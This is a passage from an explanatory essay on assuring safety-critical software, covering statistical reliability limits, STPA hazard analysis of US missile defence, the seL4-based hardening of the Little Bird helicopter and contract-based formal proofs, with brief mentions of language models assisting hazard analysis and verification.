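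Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no opinion, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. To claim much higher reliability, the assessor must have believed in it beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual reasons for such a belief were strong enough. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives about an 8% chance that it will fail on the next.

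Bridge builders avoid this difficulty by testing a structure under heavier loads than it will ever carry. Software has no equivalent test, because particular combinations of events make it fail and there is usually no single load to increase.

None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew that only after many copies had been in use. Testing also works well for functions that run rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough for the same one-in-a-billion target. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

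### Carrying a record into a new use

Reuse looks like a way out, because an old component may arrive with a long service history. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who wants to use an operating system with around 100 million failure-free hours on record. Putting that number into the formula would rule out a rate of about one failure in 22 million hours. They would accept the calculation only under strict conditions, including these:

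- The new use must present the same inputs as the old one, in the same proportions.
- Somebody must have detected and recorded every failure, including any that another device masked.
- The software must start each run from a known state, so that nothing left over from one run affects the next.

They insist that "the same" means identical. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The old users never sent that combination, so it is absent from the record. If the new system occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches. They also recall a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

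Ariane 4's record fails the condition on inputs, and the Therac-20's fails the condition on masked failures, so a strict assessor would have rejected both. But the same assessor would reject almost every other history too. Ladkin and Littlewood admit they don't know how anyone could show in practice that an operating system's inputs will be identical.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to give an old operating record partial weight in a new setting. The assessor states a few beliefs that are easy to defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000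 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The aim is to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 scenarios.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds almost nothing. That ratio seems sensible, but it depends on the belief that the new setting, summer, is no worse than the old one. The assessor had some grounds for this belief, as difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The Ariane engineers held the same sort of belief and were wrong. The method also assumes that the software itself has not changed.

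The formula for failure-free hours assumes that each hour or test is independent of the others. If tests are correlated, one success makes the next more likely, so mediocre software can also produce a long failure-free run. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a sufficiently cautious assessor's confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate.

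*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with logs in which the kinds of failure are uncertain. If a log contains two failures that could each be either of two kinds, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible split between the kinds and keeps the lowest.

### Combinations in a model's training data

A learned model, such as a program that recognises vehicles in images, has operating assumptions that nobody wrote down, because they come from its training data. NIST's methods can reveal some of them. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, shows how to measure the share of t-way combinations that any set of tests covers. An engineer can measure the coverage of a set of training images in the same way.

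Suppose the images vary in three ways: day or night, land or sea, clear or hazy. The training set contains clear and hazy days on land, clear days at sea and clear nights on land. Every value is present, so a checklist of individual values would show nothing missing. But only 9 of the 12 possible pairs of values occur. The training images don't show the sea at night, the sea in haze, or haze at night. A model moved from an army vehicle to a navy patrol boat would encounter all three conditions.

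The closest papers from 2025 and 2026 measure how well a set of tests covers combinations, not how well the training data cover them. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the methods. One counts combinations of active neurons inside the network, another covers combinations of the labels a model can give one image, and a third divides a compressed description of the images into regions and combines them. *TestifAI* (2026) deals with images altered in several ways at once. It argues that the covering arrays used in earlier work find varied tests but do not predict how a model will behave when many alterations coincide.

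The interaction rule also may not hold for such models. NIST counted failures in conventional programs, where most decisions depend on a few variables. An image model may use thousands of pixel values to produce a single answer, so the limit of six conditions is a weak guide.

Higher coverage also does not always mean that testers find more faults. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, cites evidence that neuron coverage can rise without a matching rise in the defects found. It therefore evaluates test sets by the failures they expose.

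The same paper points out that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides up the inputs, which is also true of conventional software. Suppose there are ten altered versions of an image and ten of a question. If each version counts as a value, covering all pairs takes 100 tests. If the tester instead describes each version by one of five types of alteration and one of two strengths, 25 tests cover all pairs of those values. Both sets are pairwise, but the smaller one leaves 75 of the 100 combinations of image and question untested.

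## The US missile defence hazard analysis: finding dangerous interactions without a broken part

Combination tests cover only the conditions that testers have listed, so engineers first have to work out which conditions are dangerous. They do this by hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a dangerous state. In the mid-2000s the US Missile Defense Agency needed a hazard analysis for a system built largely from existing parts.

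The Ballistic Missile Defense System joins early-warning satellites, ground radars, sensors on Aegis warships, command software and ground-based interceptors, which destroy an incoming missile by hitting it. Separate programmes had developed many of these elements, some of them years before they were combined. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the Missile Defense Agency assessed the safety of the combined system. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for the company Safeware Engineering.

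Each element had its own safety programme, but joining the elements created risks that none of those programmes covered. Even a complete list of the ways the launcher could break would not include a correct message reaching a working launcher at the wrong moment.

### Failure lists and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the two methods engineers usually use to search for hazards. They list each component, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. Many versions also rank the failures. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which analysts score severity, likelihood and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, so a failure with scores of 5, 2 and 3 gets 30 out of a possible 125.

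The other method, the fault tree, works back from a dangerous event to its causes, which analysts join with "and" or "or". Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, and AECL used it for the Therac-25. Suppose an accidental launch requires both a stray signal, with a chance of 1 in 100 a year, and a failed safety switch, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the two are independent, the tree gives a chance of one in a million a year.

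Suppose the software can also order a launch by mistake, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The true risk is then about 100 times higher than the tree's figure, and the tree gives no sign that a branch is missing. Pereira and colleagues criticize the method for giving no help in deciding which events to include, so the result depends on the analyst's experience. Either method can include software errors if the analyst thinks of them, but both lead analysts to look for things that fail.

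### How STPA works

The agency's assessors used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson had recently developed. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, whether or not anything has failed. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the method into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the system must not launch an interceptor by accident".
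2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls something else, including software, operators and commanders. Arrows show the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they consider four possibilities: it is missing when needed, it is given when it is dangerous, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
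4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one.

The last step relies on the controller's process model, which is its internal picture of what it controls. The model is a set of stored values in a program or a mental picture in a person, and feedback keeps it up to date. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen when the model no longer matches reality. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a lander like Mars Polar Lander whose computer switches off the thrusters in the air because its stored state is "on the ground".

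Analysts can make the third step more systematic by tabulating the situations in which a controller might give a command. *STPA Primer*, a teaching text to which Leveson contributed, does this for the English chemical reactor whose computer froze the valves. The software needs information on whether the plant is normal, whether the water valve is open and whether the catalyst valve is open, which makes eight possible combinations. Opening the catalyst valve is dangerous in the six where the plant is abnormal or the water valve is closed. This gives the rule that the water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens.

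### A launch command, worked through

The agency could not publish the real control structure, so Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor system. Its operators give a "weapons free" order to a fire control computer, which follows targets by radar. The computer then sends a "fire enable" command to a launch station. Before that command, the station rejects any instruction to fire. Afterwards it accepts such instructions and can begin a launch. The hazard is an accidental launch, and the analysts go through the ways in which the command could contribute to it:

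| Fire enable command | Result | Could it contribute to an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The station cannot launch | No |
| Given when there is no threat | The station can begin a launch | Yes, together with other errors |
| Too early | The station is ready to launch for longer than necessary | Yes |
| Too late | The launch is delayed | No |
| Out of order with "fire disable" | The station may stay able to launch | Yes |
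| Stopped too soon | Not applicable, since the command is a single message | No |

Which commands count as unsafe depends on the hazards chosen in the first step. If the analysts also wanted to prevent an enemy missile from getting through, a missing or late command would become unsafe too. Stopping too soon matters for activities that continue over time. Pereira and colleagues note that if commanders cut back training, operators may lose the skill to prevent an accidental launch.

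The analysts then look for reasons the computer might send the command when there is no threat. It does so if an operator orders "weapons free" while at least one track is active. The software can drop a track after a period without radar contact, after the target's predicted impact time or after a confirmed interception, and the operators choose which of these rules apply. The developers had apparently not considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three. The computer would then keep every track active. If a missile had passed at ten in the morning, a mistaken "weapons free" order at three in the afternoon would enable firing immediately, because the missile's track would still be active.

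Tests create another route to an accidental launch. Crews periodically check the system with a simulator in place of a real interceptor. The launch station reports which of the two is connected, and the computer warns the operator if this changes, but the report takes a moment to arrive. If it takes two seconds, a test command sent one second after someone connects a live interceptor would enable a real launch.

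Leveson adds a case in which the computer identifies a threat, sends "fire enable", finds that the target is friendly and sends "fire disable". The two commands travel on different channels. If "enable" takes five seconds to arrive and "disable", sent two seconds later, takes one, the station receives "enable" last and stays ready to fire at a friendly target. Engineers could prevent this by numbering the commands and having the station ignore any older than the last one it received.

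A failed or degraded channel could cause the reversal, but it could also happen with both channels working as specified. In the other two scenarios, every component works as intended. A list of failures for the computer or the launch station would probably not include these two scenarios, because they depend on message timing and on settings that operators choose.

### What the assessment established

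The agency assessed two versions of the real system, Limited Defensive Operations and Block 04. The assessors started with the existing lists of hazards. They did not expect to add many, since the system was already far along, but were looking for unknown ways those hazards could arise. They used interface documents to draw the control structure, then filled in a worksheet for every command. For each command that could be unsafe, they checked whether the requirements, design and test records showed that something would prevent it. In the fictional example, the documents did not make clear what counted as an active track, so the analysts had to interview the developers.

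Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment identified risks from joining the elements, and that managers used it to decide which risks to accept and which to reduce. They do not give the number of assessors, the duration, the number of flaws or any effect on deployment. The better-known figures come from a chapter of the *STPA Primer*, where Leveson writes that two people found so many flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment by six months to fix them. The chapter dates the work to 2003, but Leveson's 2019 essay dates it to 2005. The 2006 paper mentions plans to deal with open risks, which is consistent with a delay but does not confirm one.

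Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) claims that STPA found routes to an accidental launch that earlier analyses had missed, including extensive analyses of the individual elements. This is plausible, but it does not show how much of the result was due to the method. The STPA assessors examined the combined system after other analysts had examined its parts, so a careful team using another method might also have found new problems. Researchers would have to apply several methods to the same system to separate the effect of the method from the effect of a fresh look at the whole.

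### Trials on the same system

The most controlled of these trials used students. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each task the students had two hours of training and two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements. The table gives the averages:

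| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest, but it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so a longer session might have widened the gap. The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to use.

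The first column shows each method's share of the combined list of requirements from all three methods, so the shares add up to 100%. It cannot show how many requirements all three missed. A method that encourages people to write many narrow requirements would also score well. The results come from only nine group lists, written mostly by people with little experience of safety analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues found much less difference when they compared FMEA with an earlier STPA analysis of the same system, which warns a car's driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of them each matched a pair. Of the 30 hazards in the combined list, 11 were found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA.

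This is evidence that STPA can miss hazards the older methods find. FMEA also did as well as STPA on software errors, perhaps because the researchers used a version adapted to software. But FMEA found no interaction hazards that STPA had missed, while about two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found were interactions. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between components. The team finished the STPA analysis first, and what it learned may have helped it with FMEA. The system involved little human input, and neither method found any hazards from human error.

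Other researchers' trials gave results between these. Torkildson (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, compared a method derived from FMEA with a version of STPA extended to cover security. STPA could take longer but helped analysts find more hazards, and every method had weaknesses at some levels of autonomy. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function of a system could go wrong.

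Leveson's *STPA Primer* describes a medical blood analyser that the FDA had recalled after a serious incident. A team had spent a year on an FMEA that listed 75 dangerous scenarios but missed the one behind the recall. One person using STPA listed 175 in two weeks, including nine that led to the behaviour behind the recall. The recall came before this comparison, so hindsight may have helped the STPA analyst.

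A trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, avoids that objection. Experts in several methods analysed the same nuclear plant design without knowing that an accident had happened at a plant of that design. According to Leveson, only those using STPA found the accident scenario. This is a better test than counting hazards because someone else had already established the right answer, but it covers only one accident.

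### Objections to the method

STPA produces no probabilities. An official deciding whether a risk is acceptable, or which of 50 flaws to fix first, may want a number, and Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity. Leveson replies that probabilities suit random events, such as a part wearing out, and that software and people do not behave randomly. A fault tree that omits important causes also gives a probability that is too low, as in the example of the missing branch. AECL's figure for the Therac-25 computer selecting the wrong mode was misleading for the same reason.

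This reply is convincing against invented numbers, but engineers still need to set priorities. They can rank hazards by how bad the outcome would be, as *Engineering a Safer World* recommends for an early design. Pereira and colleagues suggest giving priority to the commands that do most to keep the system out of a dangerous state. Neither approach distinguishes a flaw that could cause an accident once a year from one that could do so once in 10,000 years. Where engineers have good data on hardware failures, they can use a fault tree for the hardware and STPA for the interactions.

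The result also depends on what analysts include in the diagram. If nobody draws the connection between the test simulator and the live launch station, no worksheet will cover it. Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage that the assessment is complete once analysts have examined every command, because users of other methods often don't know when to stop, but it is complete only with respect to the diagram. The *STPA Primer* gives a smaller example of an omission, in which an analyst lists a train door as open or closed and forgets that it can be partly open. NIST's covering arrays have the same limit, since they combine only the values that the analyst lists.

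Thomas has tried to reduce this dependence with a more formal way of writing scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps. The need for such a procedure about two decades after the missile defence assessment suggests that the fourth step had relied heavily on skill.

Much of the favourable evidence for STPA comes from people who developed or teach it. Leveson wrote in the *STPA Primer* that STPA had outperformed the traditional methods in every real-world comparison, but a later trial by Sulaman and colleagues did not fit that pattern. Even the Stuttgart experiment was not fully independent, because a member of the same research group was developing a tool for STPA.

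Leveson and colleagues also applied STPA to the aircraft wheel brake that ARP 4761, a standard aviation guide, uses as its worked example, and found hazards that the guide's process had omitted. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one participant considered this a normal way to compare methods and agreed that engineers had to do better than the traditional ones, but warned against generalising from this comparison. An example written to teach a procedure may also be less thorough than a real analysis.

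### Recent uses and language models

Newer evaluations concentrate on the effort the method requires. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it to developers of advanced AI models and cites a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google reported that the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come earlier, presumably because the defects would then have been fixed. That is a judgement made with hindsight, but the effort was small compared with four major incidents. The trial is a limited guide to missile defence, because engineers can learn from an online service's repeated failures, but an accidental launch must not happen even once.

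*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using large language models to help. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built a free tool for this, described in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). They tested it on real STPA analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that language models completed the tasks with high accuracy.

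Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so they are probably more accurate on such tasks now. But agreement with an existing analysis shows only that a model can reproduce what people found, while the purpose of the missile defence assessment was to find what they had missed. A stronger test would resemble the nuclear plant trial, with a model analysing a design whose accident is not in its training data. That is hard to arrange for well-known accidents such as those involving the Therac-25, because models have probably been trained on the published investigations.

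A tool that helps find hazards can also introduce them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety analysis tool, treating the language model, the software that checks its output, the voting mechanism and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, instructions that change between runs, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis away from a danger. The paper derives a safety constraint on the tool from each hazard.

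Voting across several runs of one model can remove occasional mistakes, but all the runs may miss the same hazard. This would be a common-mode failure, and the engineer reviewing the result would see only unanimous agreement.

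## The Little Bird helicopter: proofs about components and the systems built from them

Hazard analysis produces rules that a system must obey, such as "the water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens", and engineers then have to show that the software obeys them. Tests can cover only some of the possible situations. A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical argument that software has a stated property under stated assumptions, and it covers every input that those assumptions allow. Until recently, such proofs took so much work that engineers could prove only small parts of a system. An American military research programme tried using such proofs on a helicopter that already had working software.

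### Little Bird before and after

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The original mission software was one large program running on Linux.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included the Little Bird helicopter in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers, the only ones who could use Little Bird, then applied the tools to it.

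DARPA also hired a "red team" of professional testers to attack the helicopter's software. In 2013 they gained enough control of the original version to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere. According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that this could not happen. Little Bird had flown autonomously for years, but its designers had planned only for accidents and not for intruders.

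The researchers who built seL4, the program at the centre of the new design, describe the conversion in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In slightly simplified form, Boeing's engineers reworked the mission computer in four steps:

1. They put the existing program and its copy of Linux inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, running on seL4. This added no protection but made the next step possible.
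2. They split the program between two virtual machines, one for the ground link and one for camera-based navigation, and moved the shared network connection into a component of its own. They kept the channels between these parts as narrow as possible.
3. They rewrote the ground link, the encryption and the mission manager as small programs that did not need Linux. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine.
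4. They analysed how much protection the whole arrangement gave.

The new programs were written in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors but does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, because the computer's hardware required it. They accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

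The red team had the source code and the design documents. After six weeks of failed attacks on the new version, DARPA gave the team control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. They could not get out of it or disrupt anything else. In February 2017 they tried again while the helicopter flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, with pilots aboard, and also failed. The pilots noticed no difference from the old software.

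The exercise could reveal an assumption that the researchers had overlooked, which a proof cannot do, but one team's failure does not prove that every attacker would fail. DARPA writes that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. The seL4 researchers are more cautious, because their argument about the security of the whole aircraft was partly informal.

### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

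A kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides memory, processor time and communication channels among the other programs. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers proved that everything this code can do agrees with a mathematical specification, and they extended the proof to the compiled machine code for one family of ARM processors.

Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a channel only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to that object together with a set of access rights. The developers proved that no component can gain more access than the system's policy allows, or read or change another component's data without permission. Suppose the policy lets the camera software do nothing outside its own partition except send messages to the mission manager. Whatever the camera software does, it can fill the manager's message buffer and wake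 the manager up, but it cannot alter the stored route.

This makes seL4 attractive for reusing software, since engineers can keep an old program that nobody fully understands and still prove a limit on what it can do to the rest of the system. But the limit depends on correct permissions, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The HACMS researchers therefore used a tool that generates the permissions from a diagram of components and channels and proves that they match the diagram. Another proof covers a detailed model of the program that sets up the permissions at start-up, but not the program's actual code.

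### What isolation leaves open

A kernel that controls who may send a message does not check whether the message is true. The seL4 researchers acknowledge that an attacker who controls the camera's virtual machine could still send wrong data to the mission manager, so the mission manager checks the data it receives. This matters because, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point.

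Suppose the mission manager rejects any point more than 20 kilometres from the planned route. It would reject coordinates on another continent but accept coordinates 500 metres from the real target. The helicopter would then circle the wrong place even though no component had accessed another's memory. An accidental bug in the camera software could have the same effect as an attack. Isolation would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure either, because the diagnostic pattern that swung its nozzles arrived over the link intended for flight data.

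Another gap is that the seL4 confidentiality proof covers leaks through data the kernel stores but not leaks through timing, which seL4's developers leave to other methods. Programs on one processor share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If one program fills the cache, the next program runs more slowly, and by measuring the delay it can learn something about what the first was doing.

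Delays can also be dangerous without any leak. Suppose a control program gets 5 milliseconds of processor time in each cycle and normally needs 4. If another program slows it down so that it needs 6, it misses its deadline. The seL4 researchers calculated an upper limit on the time the kernel takes, but engineers still have to calculate limits for the programs that run on it.

Cofer and colleagues also stated two assumptions about the world outside the aircraft. They treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it wrong to limit in advance what a military operator may do. They also accepted that an enemy could jam the radio link. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the first means the proofs offer no protection against a mistaken order, like the one that led a Patriot launcher to fire at an American F/A-18 in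 2003.

DARPA reports that it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) has made a first integration of seL4 with its RapidEdge mission software, which connects autonomous behaviours to an aircraft's sensors and autopilot. The questions about data and timing apply there too, because the kernel would carry messages between autonomy software and equipment that may come from different suppliers.

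### Building a proof from contracts

Contracts specify what the data on a channel must be like, which addresses part of the problem that isolation leaves open. If component A guarantees what component B assumes, and B guarantees what the system needs, then the system has the property it needs, and nobody has to look inside A or B again. Cofer and colleagues checked such arguments with a tool called AGREE. On Little Bird, they applied it to the rules for sharing control among several ground stations, so that the aircraft would not obey a station without the necessary authority.

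The warehouse cart can serve as a two-component example:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | The cart moves at 200 centimetres per second or less | It reports a whole number from 0 to 200 |
| Braking routine | It receives a whole number from 0 to 255 | It returns the correct stopping distance for that speed |

Every number from 0 to 200 also lies between 0 and 255, so the braking routine's assumption always holds and the cart gets the correct stopping distance at every speed up to 200. On the faster cart, the sensor's guarantee becomes "a whole number from 0 to 300". The proof then fails, and a tool like AGREE would give a counterexample, such as a speed of 256. The check finds the problem without anyone suspecting an overflow or reading the routine's code, but only if somebody has written down the limit of 255. Critics of the contract proposal for Ariane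 5 doubted that the programmers would have written down such a limit.

The reasoning becomes harder when components feed each other. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes two components that each assume their input is positive and guarantee that their output is positive. If these components, W and V, each take the other's output as input, it is circular to argue that W's output is positive because V's is, and that V's is positive because W's is.

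Suppose W and V each pass on whatever number they receive. Both satisfy their contracts, since a positive input always produces a positive output. But if the number in the loop is −1, they will pass −1 back and forth forever. Neither contract covers negative inputs, so neither is broken, yet the conclusion that the outputs are positive is false.

AGREE avoids this error by putting the components in order. To prove a component's assumption at a given moment, it may use every component's guarantees from earlier moments, but only preceding components' guarantees from the same moment. If W comes first, nothing supports its assumption at the first moment, so the proof correctly fails.

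The designers can repair the system by adding a register that starts at 1 and passes V's output to W one step later. W's first input is then 1, so W's output is positive, and therefore V's is too. V's output becomes W's next input, so the same argument applies at each later step without being circular.

A similar loop could occur in an aircraft. A camera program might calculate a landmark's position from the aircraft's position, while a navigation program corrects the aircraft's position from the landmark's. Each program's output is accurate as long as the other's is. If both positions start 500 metres off, they can stay consistent indefinitely, and only an independent measurement would expose the error.

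Contracts also help when a supplier replaces a component. In *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component*, Abbasi, Ghassemi and Khosravi (2017) fill in for a system's missing part with a stand-in that can exchange messages with the other parts in almost any order. They then remove every sequence of messages that would lead to a forbidden state. The remaining sequences form the assumption that any new part must meet. Engineers can check each replacement against this assumption without verifying the whole system again, provided they have specifications for all the other parts. In two case studies, the method produced smaller assumptions than an existing method, and did so faster.

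### Requirements that contradict each other

Backes and colleagues, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, tested contract-based proof on a design with four flight control computers that check one another. The design was part of NASA's Transport Class Model, a simulation of a mid-sized, twin-engine airliner. The researchers wrote contracts for the whole system, for each computer and for three components inside each computer. On a laptop, AGREE proved a computer's contract from the contracts of its components in 115 seconds, and the whole system's contract from those of the four computers in 7 seconds.

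Translating the English requirements into contracts took far more work and exposed errors. One requirement specified how to combine four sensor readings if they differed by less or more than a tolerance, but did not cover a difference exactly equal to the tolerance.

Another error concerned how the four computers share control of an actuator, a device that moves a control surface. If one computer fails, the other three multiply their commands by 4/3, so the total stays the same (3 × 4/3 = 4). One requirement set a computer's multiplier to 0 if its command to that actuator had failed. Another set it to 1 if the computer had lost its data link with the others. Each rule is sensible, but no program can follow both if the two failures happen together. Both the engineers who wrote the requirements and the researchers who formalised them missed the conflict. AGREE found it by checking whether any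 program could satisfy the contract, and the designers then decided which rule should take priority.

Telephone engineers had run into this kind of conflict decades earlier, and "feature interaction" became a research field in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose a subscriber blocks calls from their line to a certain number, then calls a friend who forwards all calls to that number. The call goes through, although both features work as specified. Call waiting and call forwarding can also conflict if both try to handle a call that arrives while the line is busy.

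Software settings still clash in this way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, searched 25 projects and found 162 security-related combinations of settings that the software accepted without warning or explanation. Of these, 94 switched off a protection. One such pair had existed for 21 years.

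The airliner study also showed that a proof attempt can reveal a disagreement between a program and its specification, but people have to decide which one is wrong. When AGREE found a case in which a component chose a sensor value differently from its requirement, the designers decided that the component was right and changed the requirement. The researchers write that this happened often. The study assumed that all the components ran on a single clock. The designers thought this assumption was fair, but it leaves out timing faults like the race condition in the Therac-25.

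### Where the effort goes

Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, applied formal proof to the guidance and control software of the same NASA airliner. The simulation had no written requirements, so the team took 88 from a set based on federal aviation rules and, with the help of Boeing 737 training manuals, reduced them to 20 properties precise enough to check. The work took about three person-months:

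| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Building tools and preparing the models | 1.00 |
| Finding and formalising the properties | 0.75 |
| Writing assumptions about the aircraft's physics | 0.50 |
| Preparing a safety case | 0.50 |
| Splitting properties among components | 0.25 |
| Running the verification | 0.20 |

Brat and colleagues report spending 1.25 of the 3.2 months, or 39%, on the properties and the physical assumptions. This was the largest share of their time but less than half, although they describe it as most of their time. Running the verification took 6%.

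The tool proved some properties in an average of two seconds. It could not prove others even in five hours, until the team divided them into contracts for separate components. One of these properties required the autopilot to climb at a chosen rate. The model adds the commands from two autopilot controllers, one for altitude and one for the angle of climb. If the pilot chooses a climb of 3 degrees and the altitude controller contributes 2 degrees when it should be off, the aircraft receives a command for 5. The proof therefore depended on a contract that the altitude controller sends zero when disengaged. In the model the team first received, some controllers, including the altitude controller, produced output when disabled, and the team had to add the missing logic.

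All but eight of the requirements also needed assumptions about physics. The team could prove that the software commands the nose to pitch up when the aircraft should climb faster, but they had to assume that the aircraft would then climb faster. Aerospace experts confirmed these assumptions, but they were not checked by machine.

A proof covers only the assumptions people have written down, and its guarantee may not hold if they are wrong. For example, a proof that the 737 MAX's MCAS software matched its specification would not have protected the aircraft from a false sensor reading.

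### AI and the cost of proof

For a program written in a language like C, constructing the proof used to take the most effort. Anthropic says verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

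The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that for 239 such tests, no input smaller than 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try. A separate proof checker, Rocq, verified each proof, so a mistake by Claude could waste time but not produce a false result.

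The proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system. They do not cover several of the libraries running together in one product. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the ones it could prove from a larger group.

Anthropic could get specifications easily, because almost every program should avoid crashing and the fuzz tests already contained the checks. As with the static analysers that followed Ariane 5, nobody had to work out what each program was for. But a specification for a flight controller or a weapon has to include what the software is for.

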